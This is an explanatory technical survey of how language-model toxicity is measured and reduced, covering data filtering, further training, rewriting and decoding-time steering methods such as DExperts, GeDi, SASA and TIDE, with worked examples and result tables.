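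Greedy decoding also affects toxicity probability, because all k continuations are identical and the model has only one attempt. Pozzobon and colleagues warn that HELM's default settings could cause this with some companies' software. HELM also counts identical toxic texts only once but still divides by five, so a model that gives five identical continuations for each prompt would have a toxic fraction of exactly one fifth of its toxicity probability.

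All eight models from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked, come very close to that ratio. Cohere's models also took the top places in HELM for low toxicity. On toxic prompts, one of them had a toxicity probability of 9.0% and a toxic fraction of 1.8%. If its five continuations of each prompt were identical, about 9% of its text was toxic, slightly more than the 8.1% for OPT-175B, which ranked far below it. The ratio would also arise if a model wrote exactly one toxic continuation for every prompt that drew any, but it would be a strange coincidence if all eight models did so.

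**Threshold.** Many of GPT-2's worst continuations score close to 0.5. On harmless prompts, the highest scores average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.22. If they followed a bell curve, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would reduce the toxicity probability by about a third. (The 2020 paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic and its code doesn't, which hardly matters.)

**Length.** A longer continuation has more room for an insult, but it also gives the classifier more context. In the longer-text test mentioned earlier, Welbl and colleagues used continuations of up to 100 tokens with no unfinished sentences. The toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 0.44 to 0.37 for their baseline and from 0.25 to 0.22 with PPLM. Length can also change a comparison between groups. Akyürek and colleagues found that GPT-2's continuations of prompts about women were 1.07 times as toxic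 as those about men after 10 tokens, and 1.43 times as toxic after 50.

The standard test scores only the continuation, but Akyürek and colleagues scored the prompt and continuation together because classifiers are trained on whole comments and can misjudge half a sentence. If the prompt is already toxic, though, the combined text may score as toxic even if the continuation is polite. A detoxified model will then look much like its baseline.

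Scoring the continuation alone has the opposite weakness. Welbl and colleagues' instructions to their human raters include a prompt about where poor people don't deserve to live, which the model completes with "in nice houses". Those words are harmless on their own, but here they complete an insult. If the model had written "in squalor" instead, the sentence would have defended poor people. The raters therefore saw the prompt but judged only the continuation.

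A model's overall figure depends on the mix of prompts. GPT-2's toxicity probability is 0.48 on harmless prompts and 0.88 on toxic ones. About 22% of the prompts in the dataset are toxic, so the overall average is 0.57. If half were toxic, it would be 0.68. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), a study of methods for rewriting toxic text, recommends giving results for meaningful parts of a dataset as well as the overall average.

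Separate figures for harmless and toxic prompts matter because a method may work much better on one group than on the other. In DeepMind's test, PPLM lowered the toxicity probability by 43% on harmless prompts but only by 13% on toxic ones, from 0.87 to 0.76. Part of this difference arises because the measure counts every prompt that draws at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. When nearly all prompts do, a method can remove many toxic continuations and still leave at least one for most prompts. If all prompts within a group were equally risky, PPLM would have cut the share of continuations that were toxic from 2.3% to 1.1% on harmless prompts and by about 30% on toxic ones, from 7.8% to 5.5%.

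## Detoxifying through the training data

One way to detoxify a model is to change its training text. A developer can remove toxic documents before training a model, or train a finished model further on cleaner text. Further training takes far less compute, and most experiments use it.

### Filtering before training

Developers now routinely filter a training corpus by running a classifier over every document, dropping those that score above a threshold, and training the model on the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content from the corpus, then adding separate safety training.

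A filter has to distinguish abuse from text about abuse. HarmFormer, the classifier in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, has a middle category, "topical", for pages that discuss a harmful subject without being harmful. Even so, most of its false positives were pages that report on harm. A filter with this weakness also removes some journalism and history. DeepMind's experiments (discussed later) found side effects for text by and about minorities.

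Dropping whole documents also discards the harmless sentences in them. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for an unwanted ability. This reduced the models' medical ability as much as document filtering did, with less harm to other abilities. The effect grew with model size, and their largest filtered models would need roughly 7,000 times as much computation as unfiltered models to become equally good at medical text. Toxicity may be harder to filter out than medicine, because a model can build an insult from ordinary words.

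### Further training on clean text

Domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT, continues a model's original training on a narrower set of documents. Gehman and colleagues took the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, about 150,000 documents, and trained GPT-2 on them for three passes. GPT-2's toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23, the lowest figure of any method they tested with the full 25 continuations per prompt.

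On toxic prompts, the figure fell from 0.88 to 0.59. If all prompts within a group were equally likely to lead to a toxic continuation, DAPT cut the share of such continuations by more than half in both groups, from 2.6% to 1.0% on harmless prompts and from 8.1% to 3.5% on toxic ones.

GPT-2 lost little general ability, since its perplexity on other web text rose only from 18.04 to 18.57. Training on toxic documents instead gave a perplexity of 18.53, so this measure can't be used to distinguish a more polite model from a more abusive one.

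The detoxified model still produced something toxic for nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts. Gehman and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 may have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples are harder to unlearn. A simpler explanation is that DAPT makes clean text more likely without directly penalising toxic text, and that its 150,000 documents are few beside the 8 million in the original corpus. Gehman and colleagues also used Perspective both to select the clean documents and to score the results, so the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever Perspective flags, including harmless text.

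### Distilling a small detoxifying text

*UniDetox*, by Huimin Lu and colleagues, replaces the 150,000 documents with 640 short texts that a model writes for the purpose. The method has three steps:

1. Train a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech, to get a toxic model.
2. Generate text that the ordinary GPT-2 XL finds much more likely than the toxic copy does. This technique is called contrastive decoding.
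3. Train the model that needs detoxifying on the generated text.

The second step gives each possible text x a score:

score(x) = log p(x | ordinary model) − log p(x | toxic model)

In the earlier referee example, the ordinary model gave "idiot" a 9% chance. If a toxic copy gives "idiot" a logit of 3 and the other two words a logit of 0, sampling according to the contrastive score lowers that chance to 0.5%. Used alone, the score can also favour strange words that neither model would normally choose, so Lu and colleagues exclude any token less than a tenth as likely as the ordinary model's top choice.

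They also give a mathematical reason why training on such text should work. Let τ be the toxic model's weights minus the ordinary model's weights. If the difference is small, a first-order approximation gives:

score(x) ≈ −τ · ∇ log p(x | ordinary model)

The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on x moves the weights. Training on a text with a high score therefore moves the model away from its toxic copy. This argument applies only to GPT-2 XL, because τ has no meaning for a model with different weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same text also detoxifies other models.

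The main experiments used prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, and Detoxify as the scorer. The hate speech used in the first step covered gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, but not disability. The table gives toxicity probabilities for prompts about disabled people. Each figure is the mean of five runs with different random seeds, followed by the standard deviation. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

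| Model | Untouched | Trained on plain GPT-2 XL text | UniDetox, lower learning rate | UniDetox, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.82 ± 0.02 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.03 | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.47 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 0.26 ± 0.02 |
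| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.30 ± 0.02 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |

At the higher learning rate, every model improved by far more than the spread between runs. At the lower rate, UniDetox did barely better than GPT-2 XL text generated without contrastive decoding. The pattern was similar for the groups that the hate speech did cover. For those groups, LLaMA2-7B's toxicity fell from 0.58 to 0.29 at the higher rate but only to 0.55 at the lower one, with a spread of 0.01 each time.

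Training on plain GPT-2 XL text can make a model less toxic, probably because the model starts to write more like GPT-2 XL. OPT-6.7B started out far more toxic than GPT-2 XL and became much less toxic, while LLaMA2-7B-chat started out less toxic than GPT-2 XL and became more toxic.

The higher learning rate lowered LLaMA2-7B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 41.7% to 36.3%. It also made the model's continuations more repetitive, and the measure of distinct three-word sequences dropped from 0.45 to 0.27.

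### Rewriting toxic passages

Rewriting is meant to remove the abuse from a text and keep the information. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist and sexist posts. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch.

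A smaller model trained on the rewritten messages correctly answered 92% of questions about facts in the originals. However, Gemini wrote those questions under the same instructions as the rewrites, so any facts it missed could not lower the result. Rewriting also takes a lot of computation, in the worst case about a third as much as training a model on the same data, although smaller models can do it with less.

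Models that rewrite toxic text need toxic examples to learn from. *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025) compared examples labelled by people with examples written by language models, and found that training on the human-labelled ones produced better rewriting models. The human-labelled examples contained 390 different insults, while the language models kept repeating the same few.

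*Detoxification for LLM*, by Wei Shao and colleagues, combines rewriting with contrastive decoding. A small toxic model, trained on hate speech, guides a larger model that has instructions to rewrite the same hate speech politely. Before each new token, the method measures the distance δ between the two models' probabilities and converts it into a strength between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

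Shao and colleagues' soft contrastive decoding then picks the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the larger model, and it picks more of them as α grows. It subtracts α times the absolute value of the toxic model's logit from the larger model's logit for each of these tokens. They call the method soft because it leaves the logits of all other tokens unchanged.

With the same invented logits for the referee, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities is 0.82, which gives an α of 0.37. Only "idiot" is more likely under the toxic model. That word's logit falls from 0 to −1.12, and its probability falls from 9% to about 3%.

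The method produces 18 rewrites of each text, three at each of six temperatures. It keeps the one with the best average of two scores: low toxicity according to Detoxify, and similarity in meaning to the original. Shao and colleagues then trained several models on 640 of the rewritten texts. They report these toxicity probabilities for ToxiGen prompts about the groups that the hate speech covered:

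| Model | Untouched | UniDetox | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The paper's abstract reports that toxicity for GPT-2 XL falls from 0.42 with the best earlier methods to 0.18 with the new one. The fall from the unmodified model is larger.

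Soft contrastive decoding accounts for only part of the reduction in toxicity. It made a large difference for GPT-2 XL. In a simplified test, rewriting with instructions alone gave a toxicity score of 0.48, and adding the decoding step lowered it to 0.26. For the larger models, most of the reduction came from the instructions. Without any contrastive decoding, the score fell to 0.25 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.19 for OPT-6.7B and 0.18 for Falcon-7B. Ordinary contrastive decoding gave 0.15 for LLaMA2-7B, slightly better than the soft version.

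The gains may also be smaller than they look, because Detoxify both selected the rewrites and scored the final models. A rewrite can remove the rude word but keep the prejudice. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence that used a slur to claim that Jews are in charge became "the Jews have taken control". The selection rule favours this rewrite because it is close in meaning to the original and contains nothing that Detoxify easily detects. A model trained on such text may learn to express the same stereotypes politely.

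The text also got worse in other ways. The perplexity of LLaMA2-7B's output rose from 7.5 to 18.4, and its measure of distinct three-word sequences fell by half. The six models' MMLU scores fell by one to four points.

### Why UniDetox did so little for Qwen2.5-7B

In these results, UniDetox lowered Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity probability only from 0.39 to 0.38. Both figures are averages of five runs, but the table doesn't show how much the runs varied. In UniDetox's own tests the standard deviation was usually 0.01 or 0.02, so a difference of 0.01 is no evidence of an effect. Rewriting brought the same model down to 0.20 on the same prompts, so a floor effect can't explain the small change.

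The training lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 49.4% to 43.8%, a bigger loss than rewriting caused. The variety of its text changed little, with the measure of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.40 to 0.36. When Lu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B at the lower learning rate, it also lost over four points on MMLU, while its toxicity and variety hardly changed. At the higher rate, toxicity and variety both fell sharply.

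The most likely explanation is therefore that the training run was too weak. Shao and colleagues probably used the higher rate for the older models, since their UniDetox figures for OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B are all within 0.02 of the original higher-rate results. They may have used a lower rate for Qwen, or the same rate may have affected it less. They also raised the batch size (the number of texts per training step) from 8 to 16, but this evidently did little harm with the older models.

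The source of the text could matter too. GPT-2 XL, which wrote the UniDetox text, is more toxic than Qwen on this test, scoring 0.54, so learning to write like it may cancel some of the benefit. LLaMA2-7B-chat also started at 0.39, and UniDetox at the lower rate raised its score to 0.44. The rewritten texts, by contrast, came from a smaller Qwen model and were about the same groups as the test prompts.

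The choice of measure may also hide a small improvement, since Qwen's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.38 to 0.34. Training Qwen at both learning rates, on UniDetox text and on plain GPT-2 XL text, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on some toxic text makes a model easier to detoxify later. This challenges the assumption behind filtering, that a model is better off without such text.

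Their argument starts from how models represent concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is:

Eᵢ = maxⱼ≠ᵢ |vᵢ · vⱼ|

An entanglement value of 0 means the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means it shares its direction with another. Suppressing a heavily entangled concept disturbs the concepts it overlaps with. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features were the most entangled, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. A model that has seen little toxic text may therefore have no direction for toxicity that a developer could suppress without disturbing other concepts.

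To test this on real text, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with a billion weights, on the same amount of C4 plus different amounts of 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained each version twice. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the 25% version than in the version trained without 4chan.

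They then tried to detoxify the models with methods including instruction tuning, preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) and activation steering (which shifts a model's internal activity as it writes). Detoxification generally worked best when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. The table gives average Perspective scores on RealToxicityPrompts, multiplied by 100. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

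| Detoxification | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Instruction tuning | 28.00 | 25.78 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 29.67 | 13.02 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
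| Strong steering | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Before detoxification, the model trained on 4chan was much more toxic than the clean model, but after each kind of detoxification it was less toxic. The best evidence comes from preference training, after which it was less than half as toxic as the clean model at almost the same loss.

The evidence from steering is more mixed, because the same steering strength did more damage to the 4chan model. At a similar loss, the 4chan model with medium steering had a toxicity score of 14.28 and the clean model with strong steering had 13.33, so the toxic data brought no advantage on these prompts. The toxic data did help on ToxiGen, where the 4chan model scored 8.19 and the clean model scored 19.82.

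These models are small, and 10% is far more toxic text than web corpora normally contain. 4chan also has a recognisable style, so the models may have learned to avoid sounding like 4chan rather than to avoid toxicity in general. The experiment is better evidence for leaving some toxic text in the corpus than for adding 4chan text to a large commercial model's training data.

### The case for removing it

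Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, agree with Li and colleagues that later training suppresses toxic behaviour without erasing what the model has learned. Li and colleagues therefore want the model to represent toxicity clearly enough for later training to suppress it well. But Maini and colleagues want to prevent the model from learning harmful patterns in the first place, since attackers can get around the suppression.

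They scored web pages for safety from 0 to 5 with two classifiers and kept the more worrying score. They used a language model to rewrite many of the harmful pages with explanations instead of simply deleting them. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. Other harmful pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also inserted a special marker into harmful passages so that the model being trained could learn to recognise and avoid such text.

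With all these measures combined, the share of attacks that drew a harmful answer from a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, though the model also refused somewhat more harmless requests. These results don't show how much filtering alone achieved, and they measure harmful answers to attacks rather than toxic continuations.

Two other experiments weaken the case for keeping harmful text in its raw form. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models had lost most of their medical knowledge but could still learn to behave well on medical questions. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) ended pretraining with 500 million tokens of either safety text or ordinary web text. After identical further training, the models that had seen safety text lost less of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. On one set of unsafe requests, the measure of this loss was 35.7 for those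 models and 51.2 for the models that had seen web text. Neither experiment measured toxicity, so they don't refute the results from Olmo-1B.

The better choice probably depends on who controls the model. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can remove the later detoxification, and a model trained on 4chan is then the more toxic one (46.08 against 31.15 in the table). A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the detoxification, and has more to gain from a model that recognises abuse well.

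## Steering the model as it writes

A developer can steer a model as it writes, without changing its training data or weights. Such steering is easy to adjust or switch off. A filter needs access only to the finished text, while other methods need the model's next-token probabilities or internal activity.

### Blocklists and filters

A blocklist sets the probability of every listed word to zero before the model draws its next token. Used alone, it did little to detoxify GPT-2 in 2020, but it helps more when most of the remaining toxicity is swearing. In *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a list of 403 words to SASA, their own steering method (described below). On the most difficult subset of RealToxicityPrompts, the list lowered Llama-2-7B's expected maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178. A lot of the toxicity that remained with SASA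 alone was swearing, with Perspective scores of 0.38 for profanity, 0.18 for insults and 0.02 for threats.

The list also raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. Some of these prompts stop just before a swearword. One, a complaint about automated phone voices, ends with "don't give a", and a model that can't swear has no natural way to finish that phrase.

A filter works on complete texts. The model writes several continuations, a classifier scores them, and the user gets the least toxic one. The output filter that worked so well for Welbl and colleagues also relies on resampling. If each continuation has a 2.6% chance of being toxic, the chance that all four are toxic in a set of four is about one in two million. For a prompt that produces toxic text 90% of the time, that chance is 66%. These figures assume a perfect classifier, but a real filter lets through whatever its classifier misses.

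Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, compared this kind of selection with steering, for topic and sentiment rather than toxicity. Selecting the best of several texts raised the share on the desired topic only from 11.1% to 15.8%, while steering raised it to 46.9%. For sentiment, selection worked about as well as steering (41.5% and 39.6%, up from 19.3%). They attribute the difference between topic and sentiment to how often the model produces the desired kind of text without either method. Most continuations of most prompts are harmless, so selection should suit detoxification well. However, the model has to write several texts for each one used, and the user can't watch the answer appear word by word.

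### PPLM: following a classifier's gradient

PPLM, the method that Dathathri and colleagues introduced, steers each token as the model writes it. A small classifier reads the model's internal activity and estimates how likely the text is to have a desired attribute, such as being non-toxic. PPLM then takes these steps before each token:

1. It computes the gradient of the classifier's estimate, which is the direction in which a small change to the internal activity would raise the estimate fastest.
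2. It shifts the activity a little in that direction, and repeats this three to ten times.
3. It recomputes the next-token probabilities from the shifted activity and draws a token.

Let H be the model's stored record of the text so far, ΔH the shift, and a the desired attribute. Each repetition changes the shift as follows:

ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

Here α is the step size and γ controls how much the method evens out large and small gradients. Without a limit on the shifts, the text would soon satisfy the classifier but stop making sense. PPLM therefore penalises shifts that move the next-token probabilities far from the original ones. It also blends the new probabilities with the original ones before drawing a token.

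In the original test of PPLM, people judged the output of GPT-2 medium. With PPLM, the toxic share fell from 10% to 6% for the prompt "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". For strings of text that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output, it fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Later tests gave conflicting results on how well PPLM works, as discussed earlier. They consistently found it slow, because every token requires several forward and backward passes through the model.

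### GeDi: Bayes' rule

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoided gradients by using a second, smaller language model as a guide. They trained it on comments with a code in front of each one, so that it can predict text in a clean mode or a toxic mode. If both modes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns the guide's predictions into the probability that a text is clean:

P(clean | text) = P(text | clean) / [P(text | clean) + P(text | toxic)]

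A text that is nine times as likely in the toxic mode therefore has a 10% chance of being clean. (The full method also adjusts for the length of the text.) GeDi makes this calculation for every possible next token and reweights the main model's probabilities:

new probability ∝ original probability × P(clean | text with this token)^ω

The exponent ω sets the strength. GeDi also removes many of the tokens with the lowest chance of being clean.

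GeDi's guide reads the text only twice per step, once in each mode, because a language model predicts all next tokens at once. An ordinary classifier would have to reread the text with each possible next token added, tens of thousands of times per step. With GPT-2 XL, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the model alone and 3.116 for PPLM.

People rated 100 texts from each model on a toxicity scale from 1 to 3. The prompts were likely to provoke aggression without being clearly toxic themselves. GeDi lowered the average toxicity rating from 1.45 to 1.17, and the rating for linguistic quality rose slightly, from 3.23 to 3.44 out of 4.

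### DExperts: an expert and an anti-expert

DExperts, the 2021 method by Liu and colleagues, combines the predictions of three language models. The base model is the one to be detoxified. The expert is a GPT-2 model trained further on about 1.4 million comments that no rater had marked as toxic. The anti-expert is another, trained on about 160,000 comments that at least half the raters had marked as toxic. Both sets came from Jigsaw, so the method and its scorer learned from similar labels. The formula is:

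p = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

The base model's logits are z, the expert's are z⁺ and the anti-expert's are z⁻, and α sets the strength. The same formula in terms of probabilities is:

new probability ∝ base probability × (expert's probability / anti-expert's probability)^α

In an invented example, the prompt is "The new neighbours are complete" and there are three candidates for the next token. With α = 2, the calculation is:

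| Next token | Base probability | Expert / anti-expert | Ratio squared | Base × squared ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| strangers | 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| beginners | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 1.45. The insult drops from 60% to 10%, although the expert gives it half the probability that the anti-expert does. Only the ratio of these two probabilities matters, so the insult could become less likely even if the expert gave "idiots" a fairly high probability. Both models were trained on online comments, so dividing one probability by the other also cancels much of the commenting style they share.

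Before combining the models, DExperts keeps only the base model's most likely tokens. Without this step it could favour strange words, as UniDetox can, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous by chance. Suppose a nonsense token has a base probability of 0.0001 and is 100 times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert. Squaring the ratio gives 10,000, and multiplying that by the base probability gives 1, so the token would have a 41% chance in the example above. Truncating first prevents this. But it also means DExperts can only choose among the tokens that remain, and after a very abusive prompt most of those may be toxic.

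### The 2021 experiment

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 harmless prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used the standard test, with 25 continuations per prompt, and measured the perplexity of the output with the larger GPT-2 XL. The baselines included DAPT, the further training on clean documents described earlier, and PPLM, which they ran on only 1,000 of the prompts.

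| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.58 | 25.39 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.186 |
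| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.334 |

DExperts lowered the toxicity probability by three quarters, with about the same perplexity as DAPT and almost no change in the variety of the text. Small experts removed slightly more toxicity than large ones and ran faster, but their text was less fluent.

GeDi's high perplexity probably comes from its strength setting. This test used the recommended exponent of 30, which heavily penalizes tokens with even a small chance of being toxic. A token with a 99% chance of being clean keeps 74% of its weight, while one with a 90% chance keeps only 4%, which makes many harmless words much less likely. Human raters had judged GeDi's linguistic quality to be good, but they rated texts generated with a different procedure, which always took the most likely token.

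The contrast between the two experts matters more than either alone. When the non-toxic expert wrote the text by itself, the toxicity probability was still 0.464. Using only the anti-expert, with the base model in place of the non-toxic expert, gave a probability of 0.191 but doubled perplexity.

DExperts needs only the base model's output probabilities, so it can steer a model that someone else runs. Liu and colleagues applied it to Ada, a GPT-3 model for which OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Ada's toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111. They also trained experts on far less data, using about 650 comments for the anti-expert. Training took about three minutes on one graphics processor, and the resulting system performed about as well as GeDi.

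Steering is harder in languages other than English. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the lack of good experts in many languages as a bottleneck. A common alternative is to translate a text into English, detoxify it and translate it back, which can change its meaning. The result with 650 comments suggests that a small labelled collection might be enough for a new language if the base model already writes that language well.

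### Why people saw a smaller difference

Liu and colleagues also had people compare DExperts with GPT-2. They took 120 of the harmless prompts and made two pairs of continuations for each, with one text from each model in every pair. Three crowd workers judged each of the 240 pairs and could call the texts equal. The workers found the two models equally fluent, and judged DExperts less toxic "10% more often than the other way around". This probably means a gap of ten percentage points, such as 20% of judgements against 10%, with the texts rated equal in the rest.

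That looks modest beside a fall in toxicity probability from 52% to 12.8% because toxicity probability gives each model 25 attempts at every prompt, while a pair contains only one attempt by each model. If each model's continuations were all equally likely to be toxic, the earlier formula would give a toxic share of 2.9% for GPT-2 and 0.55% for DExperts. About 97 pairs in 100 would then contain no toxic text, and "equal" would be the fair rating for most of them.

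Suppose people prefer one text only when the other is toxic. If p₁ is GPT-2's toxic share and p₂ is that of DExperts, the gap in preferences is:

p₁(1 − p₂) − p₂(1 − p₁) = p₁ − p₂

This comes to a little over two percentage points. Even a model that never wrote anything toxic could win by only 2.9 points, so a ten-point gap is larger than we would expect from the automatic scores.

Several things could explain the excess. Some prompts are riskier than others, so GPT-2's true toxic share is probably above 2.9%. People may also have noticed rudeness too mild to reach the 0.5 threshold, which DExperts would reduce as well. Chance matters too. If people had a preference in 30% of the 240 pairs, the margin of error would be about seven points either way. (If "10% more often" meant that one count was a tenth larger than the other, the gap would be only a point or two, which also fits the calculation.)

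### SASA: the model as its own classifier

Later methods try to do without the extra language models. SASA, by Ko and colleagues, relies on the fact that a model's internal activity already distinguishes toxic from harmless text. They ran about 2 million labelled Jigsaw comments through the model and recorded the vector with which it represents each one. They then computed the boundary that best separates the two groups. This requires only the average vector of the harmless comments (μ₁), that of the toxic comments (μ₂), and a matrix Σ describing the spread around them:

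w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) / 2

The vector w points from the toxic side to the harmless side. For each likely next token, SASA measures how far on the harmless side the text would then be. This distance is the margin m, and it changes the probabilities as follows:

p = softmax(z + β · softmax(m))

Ko and colleagues proved that this formula gives the best trade-off between a high (rescaled) margin and staying close to the model's original probabilities, with β setting the balance.

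The main baseline for SASA was RAD (reward-augmented decoding), which uses a separate model to score candidate tokens. On harmless prompts, SASA at its strongest setting lowered Llama-2-7B's toxicity probability from 0.190 to 0.021, and RAD lowered it to 0.027. On difficult prompts, the toxicity probability fell from 0.974 to 0.447 with SASA and 0.499 with RAD. But on harmless prompts, RAD reduced toxicity more for a similar loss of fluency. Its toxicity probability was 0.069 at a perplexity of 5.65, while SASA's was 0.138 at 5.83.

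SASA's clearer advantage is speed. The Llama-2 run took 2.9 hours without steering, 3.1 with SASA and 5.6 with RAD, though the code was unoptimised. SASA used slightly more memory, at 17.3 gigabytes compared with RAD's 16.7.

The paper also lists perplexities of 32 for DExperts and 12 for SASA on GPT-2 Large (lower is better), but these aren't comparable because they come from different experiments. Unsteered GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 25 in the 2021 experiment that produced the DExperts figure, and 6.6 in the SASA experiment.

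### DSCD: contrasting the model's own layers

*DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the expert and anti-expert with layers of the model itself. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a next-token prediction can be read off after any of them. DSCD finds the layer where the model's activity differs most between a safe and an unsafe answer, and treats it as toxic. It then finds the layer whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's, and treats it as safe. The method makes tokens that the toxic layer favours less likely and those that the safe layer favours more likely. It also weakens the predictions of a third layer, which it associates with false statements.

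The tests measured how often a model gave a safe answer to requests designed to draw out harmful content. Avoiding rude continuations is a different problem, so the results don't show whether DSCD is better than DExperts. For Llama2-7b-chat, DSCD raised the average share of safe answers from 57.5% to 65.9%. Adding DSCD to DINM, a method that edits the weights, raised the share from 95.2% to 98.8%.

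DSCD lowered the fluency score from 7.33 to 6.87 for Llama2-7b-chat and from 7.22 to 6.03 for Mistral-7B, although the paper describes it as preserving fluency. Its effect on running time is unclear, because for the same Llama 2 model one table shows a decrease from 66 seconds to 57 and another shows an increase to 70.

### TIDE: adjusting the prompt's embeddings

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, left the output probabilities alone and changed the input. Inside a model, each token of the prompt is a vector called an embedding. Their method, TIDE, searches for small changes to these vectors that make the continuation less toxic:

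1. Generate a continuation and score its toxicity.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings, generate again and score the result. Do this 8 or 16 times.
3. Estimate from the scores which direction of change lowers toxicity, and move the embeddings that way.
4. Stop when the score is below 0.5, or after ten rounds.

If X is the set of embeddings, Φ(X) the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, Uᵢ the random noise and μ its size, the estimated gradient is:

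g = (1/N) Σᵢ [Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)] / μ · Uᵢ

TIDE moves the prompt's vectors in the opposite direction to g. The changes are so small that the new vectors are still closest to the prompt's original tokens.

The main test used 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with three continuations each, generated at a temperature of 0.1. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large. DeStein shifts the model's internal activity.

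| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.13 |
| SASA (β = 100) | 0.579 | 0.621 | 4.20 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.18 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.46 |
| RAD (β = 50) | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.50 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 0.062 | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.53 |

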